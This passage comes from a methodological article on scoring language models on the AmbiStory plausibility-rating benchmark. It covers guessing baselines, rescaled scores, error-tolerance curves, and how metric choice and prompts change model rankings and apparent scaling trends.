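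What guessing earns also depends on whether models can answer in decimals. The competition's organisers originally intended to allow only whole numbers, but SemEval's *Task Rules Clarification* (2026) allowed decimals and encouraged teams to use them, because they affect within-SD accuracy. The 40 percent minimum does not hold for random decimals. If the mean is 1, for example, only answers from 1 to 2 fall within a one-point band, and that is a quarter of the scale. But the best constant decimal can't do worse than a constant 4 and may do better, so an evaluator who allows decimals should look for it before deciding what counts as a good score.

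### Models near the floor

Three published scores are lower than the score for always answering 4. Wu and colleagues tested two systems that compare numerical summaries of the story and of the proposed meaning. Their within-SD accuracies were 51.3 and 50.5 percent, but their rank correlations with human ratings were only 0.109 and 0.110, so they barely distinguished more plausible meanings from less plausible ones. Meta's Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 52.2 percent and a correlation of 0.134. Since always answering 4 does better, these accuracies don't show that the three systems understood about half of the stories.

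Sumanathilaka and colleagues tested 4-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Without further training, Gemma's accuracy on the test data was 51.9 percent and Qwen's was 41.4 percent, below the random baseline. They then trained both models on AmbiStory in four ways. Training them to imitate a single rater gave 56.5 percent for Gemma and 55.0 for Qwen, and training them to produce five ratings gave 49.4 and 52.8. Adding reasoning steps gave 57.5 and 58.6. Only the versions that first estimated how difficult an item was for people were clearly more accurate than the constant answer, at 62.3 and 63.1 percent.

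The rank correlations show that the models learned more from some of this training than their accuracy suggests. Qwen's correlation rose from 0.031 to 0.369 with the five-rater training, although its accuracy was still three points below that of always answering 4. Random answers have an expected correlation of zero however wide the band is, and a constant answer has an undefined correlation because it doesn't rank the items. Correlation therefore still distinguishes between models that are close to the accuracy floor.

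The different floors also affect the competition's combined score. Random answers score about 0.23, almost entirely because of the band. The organisers' scoring script includes both the random and the constant baseline, as Gehring announced, so reporting them takes almost no extra work. The results tables of Wu and colleagues and of Islam and Erana leave them out.

### Rescaling a score

An evaluator can correct for the floor by asking how much of the available range above it a model has covered:

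rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

A model at the baseline gets 0, a model at the ceiling gets 1, and a model below the baseline gets a negative score. For AmbiStory, Gehring and Roth give a human ceiling of 0.892, based on the best-scoring rater in each group. The next table applies the formula to three of their models with each baseline.

| Model | Within-SD accuracy | Rescaled, random baseline (0.454) | Rescaled, constant baseline (0.558) |
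|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.568 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.726 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.816 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

With the constant baseline, for example, Mistral's rescaled score is (0.568 − 0.558) / (0.892 − 0.558), or about 0.03. Mistral's raw score is about 70 percent of DeepSeek's, but after rescaling, Mistral covers only 3 percent of the distance from a constant answer to the human ceiling, while DeepSeek covers 77 percent.

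The comparison slightly favours DeepSeek because its 0.816 came from a prompt with four worked examples, while Mistral's 0.568 came from a prompt with none. Without examples, DeepSeek scored 0.790, or 0.69 after rescaling. Adding examples lowered Mistral's score to 0.522, or −0.11 after rescaling.

The choice of baseline makes a big difference to Mistral and little to DeepSeek. The random baseline can test whether a model's answers contain any information about the stories. The constant baseline is the better test of whether the model is worth using, because anyone with a few human ratings could work out that 4 is a good guess. It is a little harsh on a model that has seen no ratings and so has no way to work this out. Mistral's rank correlation of 0.38 shows that its answers depended on the stories, even though its accuracy was barely above the constant baseline's.

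Small rescaled scores are also unreliable. With 930 items, an accuracy of 0.568 has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which rescaling (dividing by 0.334) increases to about 5 points. Mistral's 0.03 is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and it would be misleading to say that DeepSeek is 26 times better.

The ceiling is also debatable. Islam and Erana's average of ten models scored 0.92 on the test data, which gives a rescaled score of 1.08. The marking rule allows this because every item has at least two correct whole-number answers, so a perfect score is possible. With a ceiling of 1, DeepSeek's rescaled score would be 0.58 instead of 0.77. Either choice is defensible, but a rescaled score is hard to interpret unless the paper states both the baseline and the ceiling.

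### How a raised floor flattens a scaling curve

A simple model shows what the floor does to a trend. Suppose a language model knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses on the rest, and that a guess is correct with probability g. Its expected score is

k + (1 − k)g = g + (1 − g)k

Each one-point increase in k raises the score by 1 − g points. Under exact match, g is 0.20, so the score rises by 0.80 points. With AmbiStory's random baseline, it rises by 0.55 points. If the model falls back on answering 4 instead of guessing at random, it rises by only 0.44 points.

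Now suppose a small model knows 20 percent of the answers and a large one knows 60 percent.

| Marking rule and type of guess | Small model | Large model | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, random guesses | 36% | 68% | 32 |
| Within-SD, random guesses | 56% | 78% | 22 |
| Within-SD, always 4 when unsure | 65% | 82% | 18 |

The gap in knowledge between the small and large models is the same in every row, but accuracy rises a third less from small to large under the band, and almost half as much if both models answer 4 whenever they guess. Someone who compared only these increases could conclude that model size matters less for judging plausibility than for a task scored by exact match, but the difference comes entirely from the guesses.

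The calculation isolates the effect of the floor by treating a model as either knowing an answer or guessing. A real model may also be able to get close to the mean without hitting it. The band gives credit for that ability, which exact match misses, but the calculation leaves this benefit out.

The results of Wu and colleagues look like what a high floor would produce. The rank correlation was 0.134 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, 0.472 for an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral and 0.731 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is presumably far larger. More than half of the total improvement came between the first two models. Their within-SD accuracies were 52.2, 59.4 and 79.4 percent, with only about a quarter of the improvement between the first two, so the step from 3 to 8 billion parameters would look minor on accuracy alone. The three models are poor evidence about size because they come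 from different developers, but Wu and colleagues scored the same answers from each model in both ways, so the two measures can still be compared.

A flatter line is also harder to distinguish from no trend. The sampling error of an accuracy score is about the same under both rules, so when the gain shrinks from 32 points to 22, the evaluator needs roughly twice as many items to detect it with the same confidence. Rescaling makes the line as steep as it would have been without the guesses, but it increases the sampling error by the same factor, so the evaluator still needs the extra items.

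## How a wider band can reverse the order of models

A wider band can reverse the order of two models only if they also differ in how far off their wrong answers are, so that one is exactly right more often and the other is within the band more often. A high guessing floor can't reverse the order by itself. It makes a rise in accuracy look smaller, but if every answer is either known or guessed, the model that guesses less often always has the higher expected score.

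### Accuracy as a curve

Bi and Bennett (2003), in *Regression Error Characteristic Curves*, proposed a graph that shows both. They designed it for statistical models that predict numbers, but it works equally well for language models that give ratings. For any tolerance t,

acc(t) = share of answers with |a − m| ≤ t

where a is the model's answer and m is the reference. Plotting acc(t) against t gives a curve that rises or stays level but never falls, because an answer that is correct at one tolerance is also correct at every wider one. The curve reaches 100 percent at the model's largest error.

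Exact match and a fixed-width band are each the height of this curve at one value of t. If the references are whole numbers, exact match is the height at t = 0 and a one-point band is the height at t = 1. If the references are fractional means, exact match with the rounded mean is the height at t = 0.5, apart from ties in rounding.

The graph also gives the mean absolute error, which Bi and Bennett show is approximately the area between the curve and the 100 percent line. When all errors are whole numbers, the evaluator can calculate the mean absolute error by adding the share of answers that miss at tolerance 0, the share that miss at tolerance 1, and so on. An answer that is two points off misses at both 0 and 1, so it counts twice.

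Two models can rank differently under exact match and the one-point band only if their accuracy curves cross between those two tolerances. A crossing at a wider tolerance does not affect either score.

If one model's curve is never below the other's and is above it somewhere, the first model has what statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance over the second. For any tolerance, the dominant model has at least as large a share of its answers within it, so no fixed tolerance can put the other model ahead. Neither can any other rule that depends only on the size of each error and never penalizes a larger error less than a smaller one.

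Dominance compares shares of answers, so the dominant model can still be worse on particular items. *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods* (Pernot and Savin, 2020) compares two ways of calculating the band gap, a property of materials. The better method had a mean absolute error of 0.50 electronvolts, against 1.17 for the other, but on 15 percent of the materials its error was larger, by 0.37 electronvolts on average. Its curve gives the impression that its errors were consistently smaller. The curves can't show the exceptions because they don't record which errors belong to the same material.

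Widening the tolerance doesn't always change the order of language models much. In *QCBench*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models chemistry problems with numerical answers and plotted accuracy against the permitted relative error. At strict tolerances, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-4 scored above 42 percent, while the weakest models scored below 17 percent. At the widest tolerance, o3 passed 80 percent and the weakest models struggled to reach 50. Some close pairs may have changed places, but the ranking largely held, so the choice of tolerance would not change which models look strong.

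The curve can also reveal a mismatch between two marking rules, as in another result from the same benchmark. Grok-4 scored 43.3 percent under the tolerant rule and 46.1 percent under a supposedly stricter one, which would be impossible if the rules differed only in width. Xie and colleagues attribute such gains to models correcting their own reasoning. But a separate small model applies the second rule to finished answers, and in one case it accepted −34.2 where the reference was 34.2. It seems more likely that this marking model accepts some answers that the numerical rule rejects.

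### When each item has its own band

AmbiStory's band is wider for some items than for others, so within-SD accuracy cannot be read off the ordinary error curve at a single tolerance. Dominance therefore guarantees less. Suppose a test has two items. The first has a band of 1 point either side of the mean, and the second has a band of 1.96 points either side, as it would if its ratings were 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5.

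| Model | Error on the narrow-band item | Error on the wide-band item | Within-SD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.8 | 50% |
| B | 0.9 | 1.8 | 100% |

Model A's smaller error (0.8) is below B's (0.9), and its larger error (1.5) is below B's (1.8), so no fixed tolerance would put B ahead. B still scores higher under the variable band because its larger error falls on the item where the raters disagreed and the band is wider.

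The evaluator can again read accuracy from one curve per model by dividing each error by the width of that item's band. Within-SD accuracy is the height of this scaled curve at 1. A's scaled errors are 1.5 and 0.41, and B's are 0.9 and 0.92, so their curves cross. A model whose scaled curve dominates stays ahead if the evaluator widens or narrows every band by the same factor.

Another option is to draw a separate curve for each group of items with the same band width. If one model dominates in every group, the variable band can't reverse the order. In AmbiStory's test set, the largest group is the items with the one-point minimum.

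### One family with opposite trends

The following invented numbers show how far two trends computed from the same answers can diverge. Three models of one family answer items whose reference answers are whole numbers, and no answer is more than two points from the reference.

| Model | Exactly right | One point off | Two points off | Within one point | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
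| Small | 25% | 60% | 15% | 85% | 0.90 |
| Medium | 38% | 40% | 22% | 78% | 0.84 |
| Large | 50% | 22% | 28% | 72% | 0.78 |

Exact match doubles from the small model to the large one, but accuracy within one point falls by 13 percentage points. Scale therefore appears to help if a paper reports only exact match, and to hurt if it reports only accuracy within one point.

The large model's share of answers that are one point off is 38 percentage points lower. Its share of exactly right answers is 25 percentage points higher, and its share of answers that are two points off is 13 percentage points higher. Exact match reflects only the gain in exactly right answers, because all wrong answers score the same, while the band reflects only the increase in answers that are two points off, because an answer one point off counts as correct. The mean absolute error reflects both changes and improves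 by 0.12, because the gain is larger than the loss.

All the trends accurately describe the answers, because the large model is exactly right more often and also badly wrong more often. Whether that makes it better depends on how much worse a two-point error is than a one-point error, and each metric contains an assumption about this.

| Metric | Cost of a one-point error | Cost of a two-point error | Small | Medium | Large |
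|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Mean squared error | 1 | 4 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.34 |
| One-point band | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The last three columns give the average penalty per answer, so lower is better. If the penalty is 1 for a one-point error and c for a two-point error, the small model's average is 0.60 + 0.15c and the large model's is 0.22 + 0.28c. These are equal when c is about 2.9, with the large model better below that value and the small model better above it. The medium model ranks between the other two except when c is between about 2.86 and 3, where it is the worst of the three.

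The user has to decide whether a two-point error is roughly three times as bad as a one-point error. Suppose a translation program uses the ratings to decide which meaning of an ambiguous word to translate. Rating the right meaning 4 instead of 5 would probably do no harm, but rating it 2 instead of 4 could make the program choose the wrong word. The band's trend is more relevant here, and the small model may be the better choice. A psychologist who needs sentences that people rate exactly 3 has little use for a near miss, so exact match is more relevant.

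Some benchmarks state these costs openly. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WirelessBench*, a set of engineering problems about wireless networks, give a numerical answer full credit if it is within 1 percent of the reference, 0.9 if it is within 5 percent and 0.7 if it is within 10 percent. Beyond that it gets nothing. Mistakes that could cause an outage, such as confusing two units of power, also get zero. Apart from those unit checks, the score is a weighted average of three points on the error curve:

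0.1 × acc(1%) + 0.2 × acc(5%) + 0.7 × acc(10%)

The rule puts most of the weight on the widest tolerance, so it favours models that are usually close to the human mean over models that occasionally match it exactly. It never ranks a model above one that does at least as well at every tolerance.

Tong and colleagues also scored the systems by near-exact match, allowing an error of 0.1 percent. ADAS, a method that designs AI agents automatically, scored 52.07 percent, and GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored 51.82. With the tiered credit, GPT-4o led 68.00 to 62.32. The paper ranks GPT-4o above ADAS in both cases, which contradicts its near-exact scores. ADAS's quarter-point lead under near-exact match is too small to mean much, but GPT-4o clearly gained more from the tiered credit, about 16 points compared with 10 for ADAS.

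### What average errors reveal about a crossing

In the invented family, the mean absolute error improves with size while the mean squared error gets worse. Bi and Bennett prove that two models' curves must cross whenever these averages rank the models differently. The proof sorts each model's errors from smallest to largest. If the first model's curve is never below the second's, each of its errors is no larger than the error at the same position in the second model's list. This remains true when the errors are squared, so neither average can be larger for the first model. If the averages rank the models differently, each curve must therefore be below the other somewhere.

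This check is useful because papers often publish the averages without the individual answers. It works in only one direction, since curves can cross even when both averages agree.

Pernot and Savin (2018) give an example with real data in *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods*. They compared nine methods for calculating how much energy it takes to break a molecule into atoms, testing them on more than 200 molecules. The table shows two of the methods, with tolerances in kilocalories per mole per atom.

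| Method | Within 0.25 | Within 0.5 | Within 1 | Within 2 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM-B3LYP | 41% | 62% | 76% | 86% | 0.90 |
| B97-1 | 20% | 35% | 75% | 92% | 0.85 |

B97-1 has a lower mean absolute error than CAM-B3LYP and a lower mean squared error (about 1.5 against 2.6, calculated from the published bias and spread). Yet CAM-B3LYP is far ahead at a tolerance of 0.5, level at 1 and behind at 2. Its lead at 0.5 is much too large to be chance. Its six-point deficit at 2 is less certain, because it is only about twice its standard error.

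Bi and Bennett suggest trusting the ranking when both averages agree. That is reasonable for someone who cares about average error, but it would mislead a chemist who needs results within half a kilocalorie. *A Visualization for Comparative Analysis of Regression Models* (2026) argues that standard averages filter out weak models well but often hide differences between strong ones. Models with similar averages are also the most likely to change order when the tolerance changes.

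An evaluator who used only rules suited to the human mean could still see the order of models reverse. Statisticians call a rule consistent for the mean if a forecaster who knows only how likely each outcome is gets the best expected score by reporting the mean. Squared error is consistent in this sense, but so are other rules, and *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) explains that consistent rules can rank two forecasts differently unless one forecast is better under all of them.

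*Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) gives an example with two forecasts that each divide 100 percent among categories. Squared error is lower for the forecast that is closer on the two large categories, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which depends on the ratios between shares, is lower for the other. Both rules are consistent for the mean, so knowing that the mean is the right target isn't enough to decide which errors matter most.

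### A noisy model and a biased one

Errors can also differ in direction. Suppose one model's errors follow a normal distribution around zero with an SD of 1, so it is right on average but unreliable on any one item. Another model's answers are on average 0.8 points too high, but they vary around that bias with an SD of only 0.4. For a bias of μ and an SD of σ, the share of answers within a tolerance t is

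Φ((t − μ) / σ) − Φ((−t − μ) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This is equivalent to the formula that Pernot and Savin use. For the biased model at t = 1, the first term is Φ(0.5), or 0.69, and the second is practically zero.

| Model | Within 0.5 | Within 1 | Within 1.5 | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, SD 1 | 38% | 68% | 87% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
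| Bias 0.8, SD 0.4 | 23% | 69% | 96% | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The noisy model scores much higher at a tolerance of 0.5, which corresponds to exact match with the rounded mean. The curves cross just below a tolerance of 1, and the biased model scores much higher at 1.5. On a test of AmbiStory's size, the difference at 1 would be too small to distinguish from sampling error, so two very different models would appear tied on a benchmark with a one-point band. Their mean absolute errors are also practically equal.

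The biased model's curve stays low at small tolerances, then climbs steeply once the tolerance is about as large as the bias. Bi and Bennett produced this shape by adding 1.5 to every prediction of an otherwise correct model. At small tolerances, the shifted model did worse than one that always predicted the average, but it overtook that model as the tolerance grew. They recommend treating this shape as a sign of bias.

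A simpler check is the average of the signed errors, which keeps the plus and minus signs. It is close to zero for the noisy model and 0.8 for the biased one. The check is worthwhile because a constant bias is easy to remove. If a developer measures it on some items with human ratings and subtracts 0.8 from every answer, the biased model gets 79 percent within 0.5 and 99 percent within 1, and it dominates the noisy model. No such correction exists for random errors. A developer who can adjust the answers should therefore prefer the biased model even though it loses under exact match. (On a scale from 1 to 5 the correction would work less well near the ends, where answers have no room to be too high or too low.)

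### Behaviours that make curves cross

Some answering habits raise one part of the error curve and lower another. If such a habit becomes stronger or weaker as models grow, accuracy can rise with model size under one metric and fall under another, even when the models' understanding of the items hardly changes.

Cautious answers near the middle of the scale are rarely exactly right on clear items, but they are also rarely far off. Suppose two models cannot tell apart the items in a group where the human mean is 5 on 40 percent of items, 4 on 25 percent and 3 on 35 percent. One model always answers 5 and the other always answers 4.

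| Answer | Exact match | Within one point | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 40% | 65% | 0.95 |
| Always 4 | 25% | 100% | 0.75 |

The two models' answers carry equally little information about the individual items, yet each model scores higher under one of the accuracy rules. The best answer under exact match is the most likely value, while the best answer under a band is the value whose surrounding band contains the most probability. Llama 3.1's tendency to answer almost only 2 or 4 therefore suits a one-point band. Instructing a model to "avoid extreme ratings" could improve its band accuracy without improving its judgment.

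Confident answers at the ends of the scale have the reverse effect. They match the human mean when people agree that a meaning is impossible or certain, but are far off when people disagree, because the mean then lies nearer the middle. Individual human raters also favour the ends of the scale, so a larger model that imitated them more closely could gain exact matches on items where people agree and fall outside the band more often on items where they disagree.

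Constant bias has its greatest effect when there is no random error. For example, a model whose answers are always exactly one point too high scores 0 percent by exact match and 100 percent with a one-point band.

Whole-number answers affect the comparison because human means are usually fractions. Suppose a model would answer 3.5 but has to round up to 4. If the human mean is 2.6, rounding increases the error from 0.9 to 1.4 and moves the answer out of a band of one point on either side of the mean. If the mean is 4.6, rounding reduces the error from 1.1 to 0.6 and moves the answer into the band. A comparison between a model that answers in decimals and one that answers in whole numbers therefore reflects the answer format as well as differences between the models.

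Averaging several models' answers makes large errors rarer, but it also makes some exact answers slightly wrong. Suppose that on each item in a set, two of three models are exactly right and the third is two points off, and that each model is wrong on a third of the items. Each model then scores 67 percent under both exact match and the one-point band. The average of their answers is always two-thirds of a point off, so it scores 100 percent with the band but 0 percent by exact match, even after rounding, because two-thirds rounds up to a full point. The mean absolute error is 0.67 for each model and for the average.

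Islam and Erana averaged the ratings of ten models, each with three different prompts, on AmbiStory's development data. The average had a within-SD accuracy of 0.93, against 0.83 for the best single model with one prompt. The rank correlation rose less, from 0.80 to 0.86, but this means the average also ordered the items better, so its advantage did not come only from the width of the band. The paper gives no exact-match scores, so it's unclear whether the average would also have won under that rule. Averaging works best when the models make different mistakes, because if they all rate a meaning too high, the average will be too high as well.

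## What published results show when models are scored more than one way

Researchers who test models on AmbiStory usually score each set of answers by both within-SD accuracy and rank correlation with the human means. None of the AmbiStory results below includes exact match. A brief search found no other study that reports both exact match and within-SD accuracy for one model family, but it also did not find the organisers' overview paper on the SemEval competition. This section therefore has no real example to compare with the invented family whose exact-match score rose with size while its within-SD accuracy fell.

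AmbiStory can still be used to check whether accuracy within one standard deviation of the human mean and correlation lead to the same conclusions about larger models. Evidence on strict and lenient marking of the same answers comes from engineering and chemistry benchmarks, where each question has a right answer. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the results are more useful for understanding the metrics than for judging what models can do now.

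### The original AmbiStory results

Gehring and Roth tested seven models with two prompts, one containing only instructions and one that added four worked examples. The table gives rank correlation (ρ) and within-SD accuracy for each prompt.

| Model | Parameters | ρ, no examples | Within-SD, no examples | ρ, four examples | Within-SD, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 0.382 | 56.8% | 0.209 | 52.2% |
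| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.462 | 66.3% | 0.491 | 69.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 0.606 | 63.4% | 0.607 | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 0.740 | 79.0% | 0.767 | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | undisclosed | 0.726 | 72.6% | 0.737 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 0.756 | 75.5% | 0.742 | 72.5% |
| o3 | undisclosed | 0.753 | 76.3% | 0.742 | 76.0% |

The paper's summary that scores were "roughly scaling with model size" is a fair first impression, but readers can check it on only four of the models because OpenAI has not published the sizes of the other three.

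On those four, rank correlation rises at every step with both prompts. Within-SD accuracy does not. It falls from Llama to Mixtral by 2.9 points without examples and by 4.5 points with them, although Mixtral has about six times as many parameters. (Mixtral uses only about 13 billion of them for any one word, but that is still more than Llama has.)

The gap in correlation between Llama and Mixtral is much too large to be due to chance, but the gap in accuracy is less certain. With 930 items, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points if the models' errors are unrelated, so chance could easily produce a gap of 2.9 points and might produce one of 4.5. The safest reading is that Mixtral orders the items much better than Llama, but its answers fall inside the band no more often and may do so less often.

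In two pairs, both models come from the same developer, which makes these pairs a better test of size. Mixtral beats Mistral 7B under both metrics. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o beats GPT-4o-mini by 0.030 in correlation and 2.9 points in accuracy. With four examples, it leads by only 0.005 in correlation and trails by 0.1 points in accuracy. For the GPT-4o pair, changing the prompt affects the apparent benefit of size more than changing the metric does.

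The paper's scores for Mistral 7B are inconsistent. The main table gives 56.8 percent without examples and 52.2 percent with them. When accuracy is split by whether the story has an ending, Mistral gets 50.3 percent on both kinds of story without examples, and 63.5 and 64.8 percent with them. Neither pair can average to the figure in the main table. Only the split figures fit the paper's statement that examples helped Mistral greatly. If the split figures are right, Mixtral's lead over Mistral with examples is only about half a point when answers within one standard deviation of the human mean count as correct.

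The ranking of the strongest models also changes with the metric. Without examples, GPT-4o has the highest correlation, followed by o3 and DeepSeek-V3, and scoring by the one-standard-deviation band reverses that order. But their correlations differ by at most 0.016, so the reversal reflects a near tie on correlation more than a real conflict between the metrics. With examples, DeepSeek leads on both metrics.

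### How Llama's answers affect its scores

Llama probably does better on the one-standard-deviation band than on correlation because it answered almost only 2 (42.5 percent of items) or 4 (56.6 percent). One of those answers is always within a point of the human mean, as explained in the discussion of guessing.

Using only two ratings also limits the rank correlation, but not by very much. If a model gives the higher of two ratings to a share q of the items, and no two human means are equal, its largest possible correlation is

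√(3q(1 − q))

For q = 0.57, this is about 0.86, which is above Gehring and Roth's upper bound of 0.834 for people. Llama's actual correlation was below 0.5, so the model must also have put many meanings on the wrong side of the scale. Some of these wrong answers still fall within the one-standard-deviation band. On an item with the ratings 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, for example, both 2 and 4 count as correct. Choosing the wrong one does not lower accuracy, but it does disturb the order of the items.

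The paper doesn't report how often Mixtral gave each rating, so the two models' rating patterns can't be compared directly. Changing Llama's pattern while keeping its size the same provides better evidence. Gehring and Roth did this by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral (training them further) to predict the rounded human means. The table shows the results when the prompt contained no examples.

| Model | ρ before | ρ after | Within-SD before | Within-SD after |
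|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.462 | 0.725 | 66.3% | 69.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.382 | 0.692 | 56.8% | 72.6% |

After training, Llama ordered the items as well as GPT-4o-mini did, but its accuracy had risen by only 3.5 points. Mistral's correlation improved about as much as Llama's, and its accuracy rose by 15.8 points. The trained Llama therefore scores higher than the trained Mistral on correlation but lower on accuracy within one standard deviation of the human mean.

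Llama's new answers explain much of this. Its ratings now covered the whole scale, but it answered 1 on 25.8 percent of items, while only 11.7 percent of the human means round to 1. At least 14 percent of items therefore got a 1 when their mean rounded to a higher number. An answer of 1 is risky under the one-standard-deviation band because it counts as correct only if the mean is at most 2 or the raters disagreed widely. Training made Llama much better at ordering the items, but it also replaced safe answers with riskier ones.

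Exact match might have improved by much more than the score for the one-standard-deviation band, though the paper doesn't show whether it did. For each rating, the number of exact matches cannot exceed the number of times the model gave that rating, or the number of human means that round to it. Adding up the smaller of these two shares for each rating gives Llama a ceiling of 46.8 percent before training and 77.7 percent after it. The published shares combine both prompts, so these ceilings are averages.

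Human means round to 2, 3 or 4 on 78 percent of the items without a story ending, compared with 66 percent of the items with one, so the unfinished stories should favour a model that avoids 1 and 5. With four examples in the prompt, the untrained Llama scored 73.9 percent on unfinished stories and GPT-4o scored 70.0 percent. On stories with an ending, Llama scored 67.1 percent and GPT-4o scored 73.7 percent. Llama's lead on unfinished stories could be chance, since there are only 310 such items. But a benchmark made up of unfinished stories might well have shown a model with 8 billion parameters level with GPT-4o.

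### When the prompt changes the trend

The competition results were closer to a declining trend. Islam and Erana tested OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 on the 588 development items with three prompts. In the basic prompt, they asked for a rating and a short reason. In the step-by-step prompt, they asked the model to work through five stages of analysis first. In the comparative prompt, they showed both meanings of the word and asked for a rating of each.

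| Prompt | Metric | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Within-SD | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Basic | ρ | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Step-by-step | Within-SD | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Step-by-step | ρ | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Comparative | Within-SD | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Comparative | ρ | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Within-SD accuracy falls at each step from nano to GPT-5.1 with the comparative prompt, rises at each step with the step-by-step prompt, and is highest for the middle model with the basic prompt. Someone who saw only the accuracies for the comparative prompt could conclude that larger models are worse at this task, but the correlation for that prompt is highest for the middle model.

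The decline is weak evidence for other reasons too. A four-point difference on 588 items is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. OpenAI has not disclosed the three models' sizes, although judging by their names, nano is presumably smaller than mini. GPT-5.1 was released later than the other two, so the last step changes the version as well as the size.

Most of the change in trend comes from nano. Switching from the basic to the comparative prompt raised its accuracy by 10 points but its correlation by only 0.01. Including both meanings in the prompt evidently moved nano's ratings closer to the human means without much improving their order. GPT-5.1 gained only two points of accuracy, perhaps because its ratings already reflected the other meaning when the prompt left it out.

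In the same experiments, the metrics agree on two pairs of models. GPT-4o does better than GPT-4o-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash does better than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with all three prompts and under both metrics. The size of the improvement still depends on the metric. With the basic prompt, accuracy rises only from 0.65 for Flash-Lite to 0.69 for Flash, while the correlation rises from 0.59 to 0.75.

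When the evaluation phase began in January 2026, the organisers changed the metric for choosing the winner to the average of correlation and accuracy (Gehring, 2026, *Evaluation Phase Starting Now*). For the results in the original AmbiStory table, this average puts Mixtral ahead of Llama, 0.62 to 0.56, and hides the dip in accuracy. For the GPT-5 models with the comparative prompt, the averages are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.78, which looks like a small decline and hides that only one of the two metrics falls steadily. A single average is convenient for a competition, but a paper about scaling should report correlation and accuracy separately.

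### Whether prompt design matters more than scale

Wu and colleagues based their claim that it does both on GPT-4o's lead over the newer GPT-5.2 and on the fact that a better prompt helped GPT-5.2 considerably. The table gives their test results with that prompt, which asked the models to judge the beginning, the ambiguous sentence and the ending separately and then apply fixed rules.

| Model | ρ | Within-SD accuracy |
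|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.134 | 52.2% |
| Ministral 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.472 | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.696 | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.717 | 76.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.722 | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.731 | 79.4% |

A paired bootstrap tested the differences by repeatedly redrawing the test items at random and comparing both models on each new set. GPT-4o's 3.4-point lead over GPT-5.2 in accuracy was statistically significant, but its lead in correlation was not (p = 0.317). The comparison with GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. The claim that the older model is better is therefore supported only when answers are scored by whether they fall within one standard deviation of the human mean.

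Even the significant result provides little evidence about scale, because the two models come from different generations and OpenAI has not published the size of either. The size order is clearer for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 scores better under both metrics, though these two models also differ in version.

The evidence about prompts is also narrow, because Wu and colleagues tried both prompts only on GPT-5.2. One prompt gave five rated examples, and the other gave decision rules instead. Switching from the examples to the rules raised GPT-5.2's correlation from 0.635 to 0.717 and its accuracy from 71.3 to 76.0 percent, but it's unclear whether removing the examples or adding the rules helped.

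Across the table, the choice of model matters far more than the prompt. With the prompt held constant, going from the 3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o adds about 0.60 in correlation and 27 points of accuracy, compared with 0.08 and 5 points for the change of prompt. Some of that gap must come from differences in training data and methods, but the results give no reason to think that scale is the minor factor. The conclusion is more reasonable if it covers only the GPT models, because their correlations span just 0.035, less than half of what GPT-5.2 gained from the better prompt.

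### One model with different prompts in different papers

Three groups ran GPT-4o on the AmbiStory test set, so their scores show how much results vary when the model stays the same. Sumanathilaka and colleagues sorted the training items into ambiguous, clearly plausible and clearly implausible ones, then, for each test story, added the one or three most similar stories from each category as examples.

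| Study and prompt | ρ | Within-SD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gehring and Roth, no examples | 0.756 | 75.5% |
| Gehring and Roth, four examples | 0.742 | 72.5% |
| Wu and colleagues, decision rules | 0.731 | 79.4% |
| Sumanathilaka and colleagues, no examples | 0.741 | 79.2% |
| Sumanathilaka and colleagues, one per category | 0.746 | 80.2% |
| Sumanathilaka and colleagues, three per category | 0.755 | 79.8% |

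The correlations lie within 0.025 of each other, but the accuracies differ by up to 7.7 points. The highest correlation goes with the second-lowest accuracy. Changing the prompt seems to have moved GPT-4o's ratings up or down the scale, or closer to the middle, without changing their order much.

A spread of 7.7 points is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and either GPT-4o-mini or o3 in the original study. Inferring a scaling trend from a small model's accuracy in one paper and a large model's in another would therefore be a mistake. Rank correlation seems safer for comparisons across papers, at least for GPT-4o.

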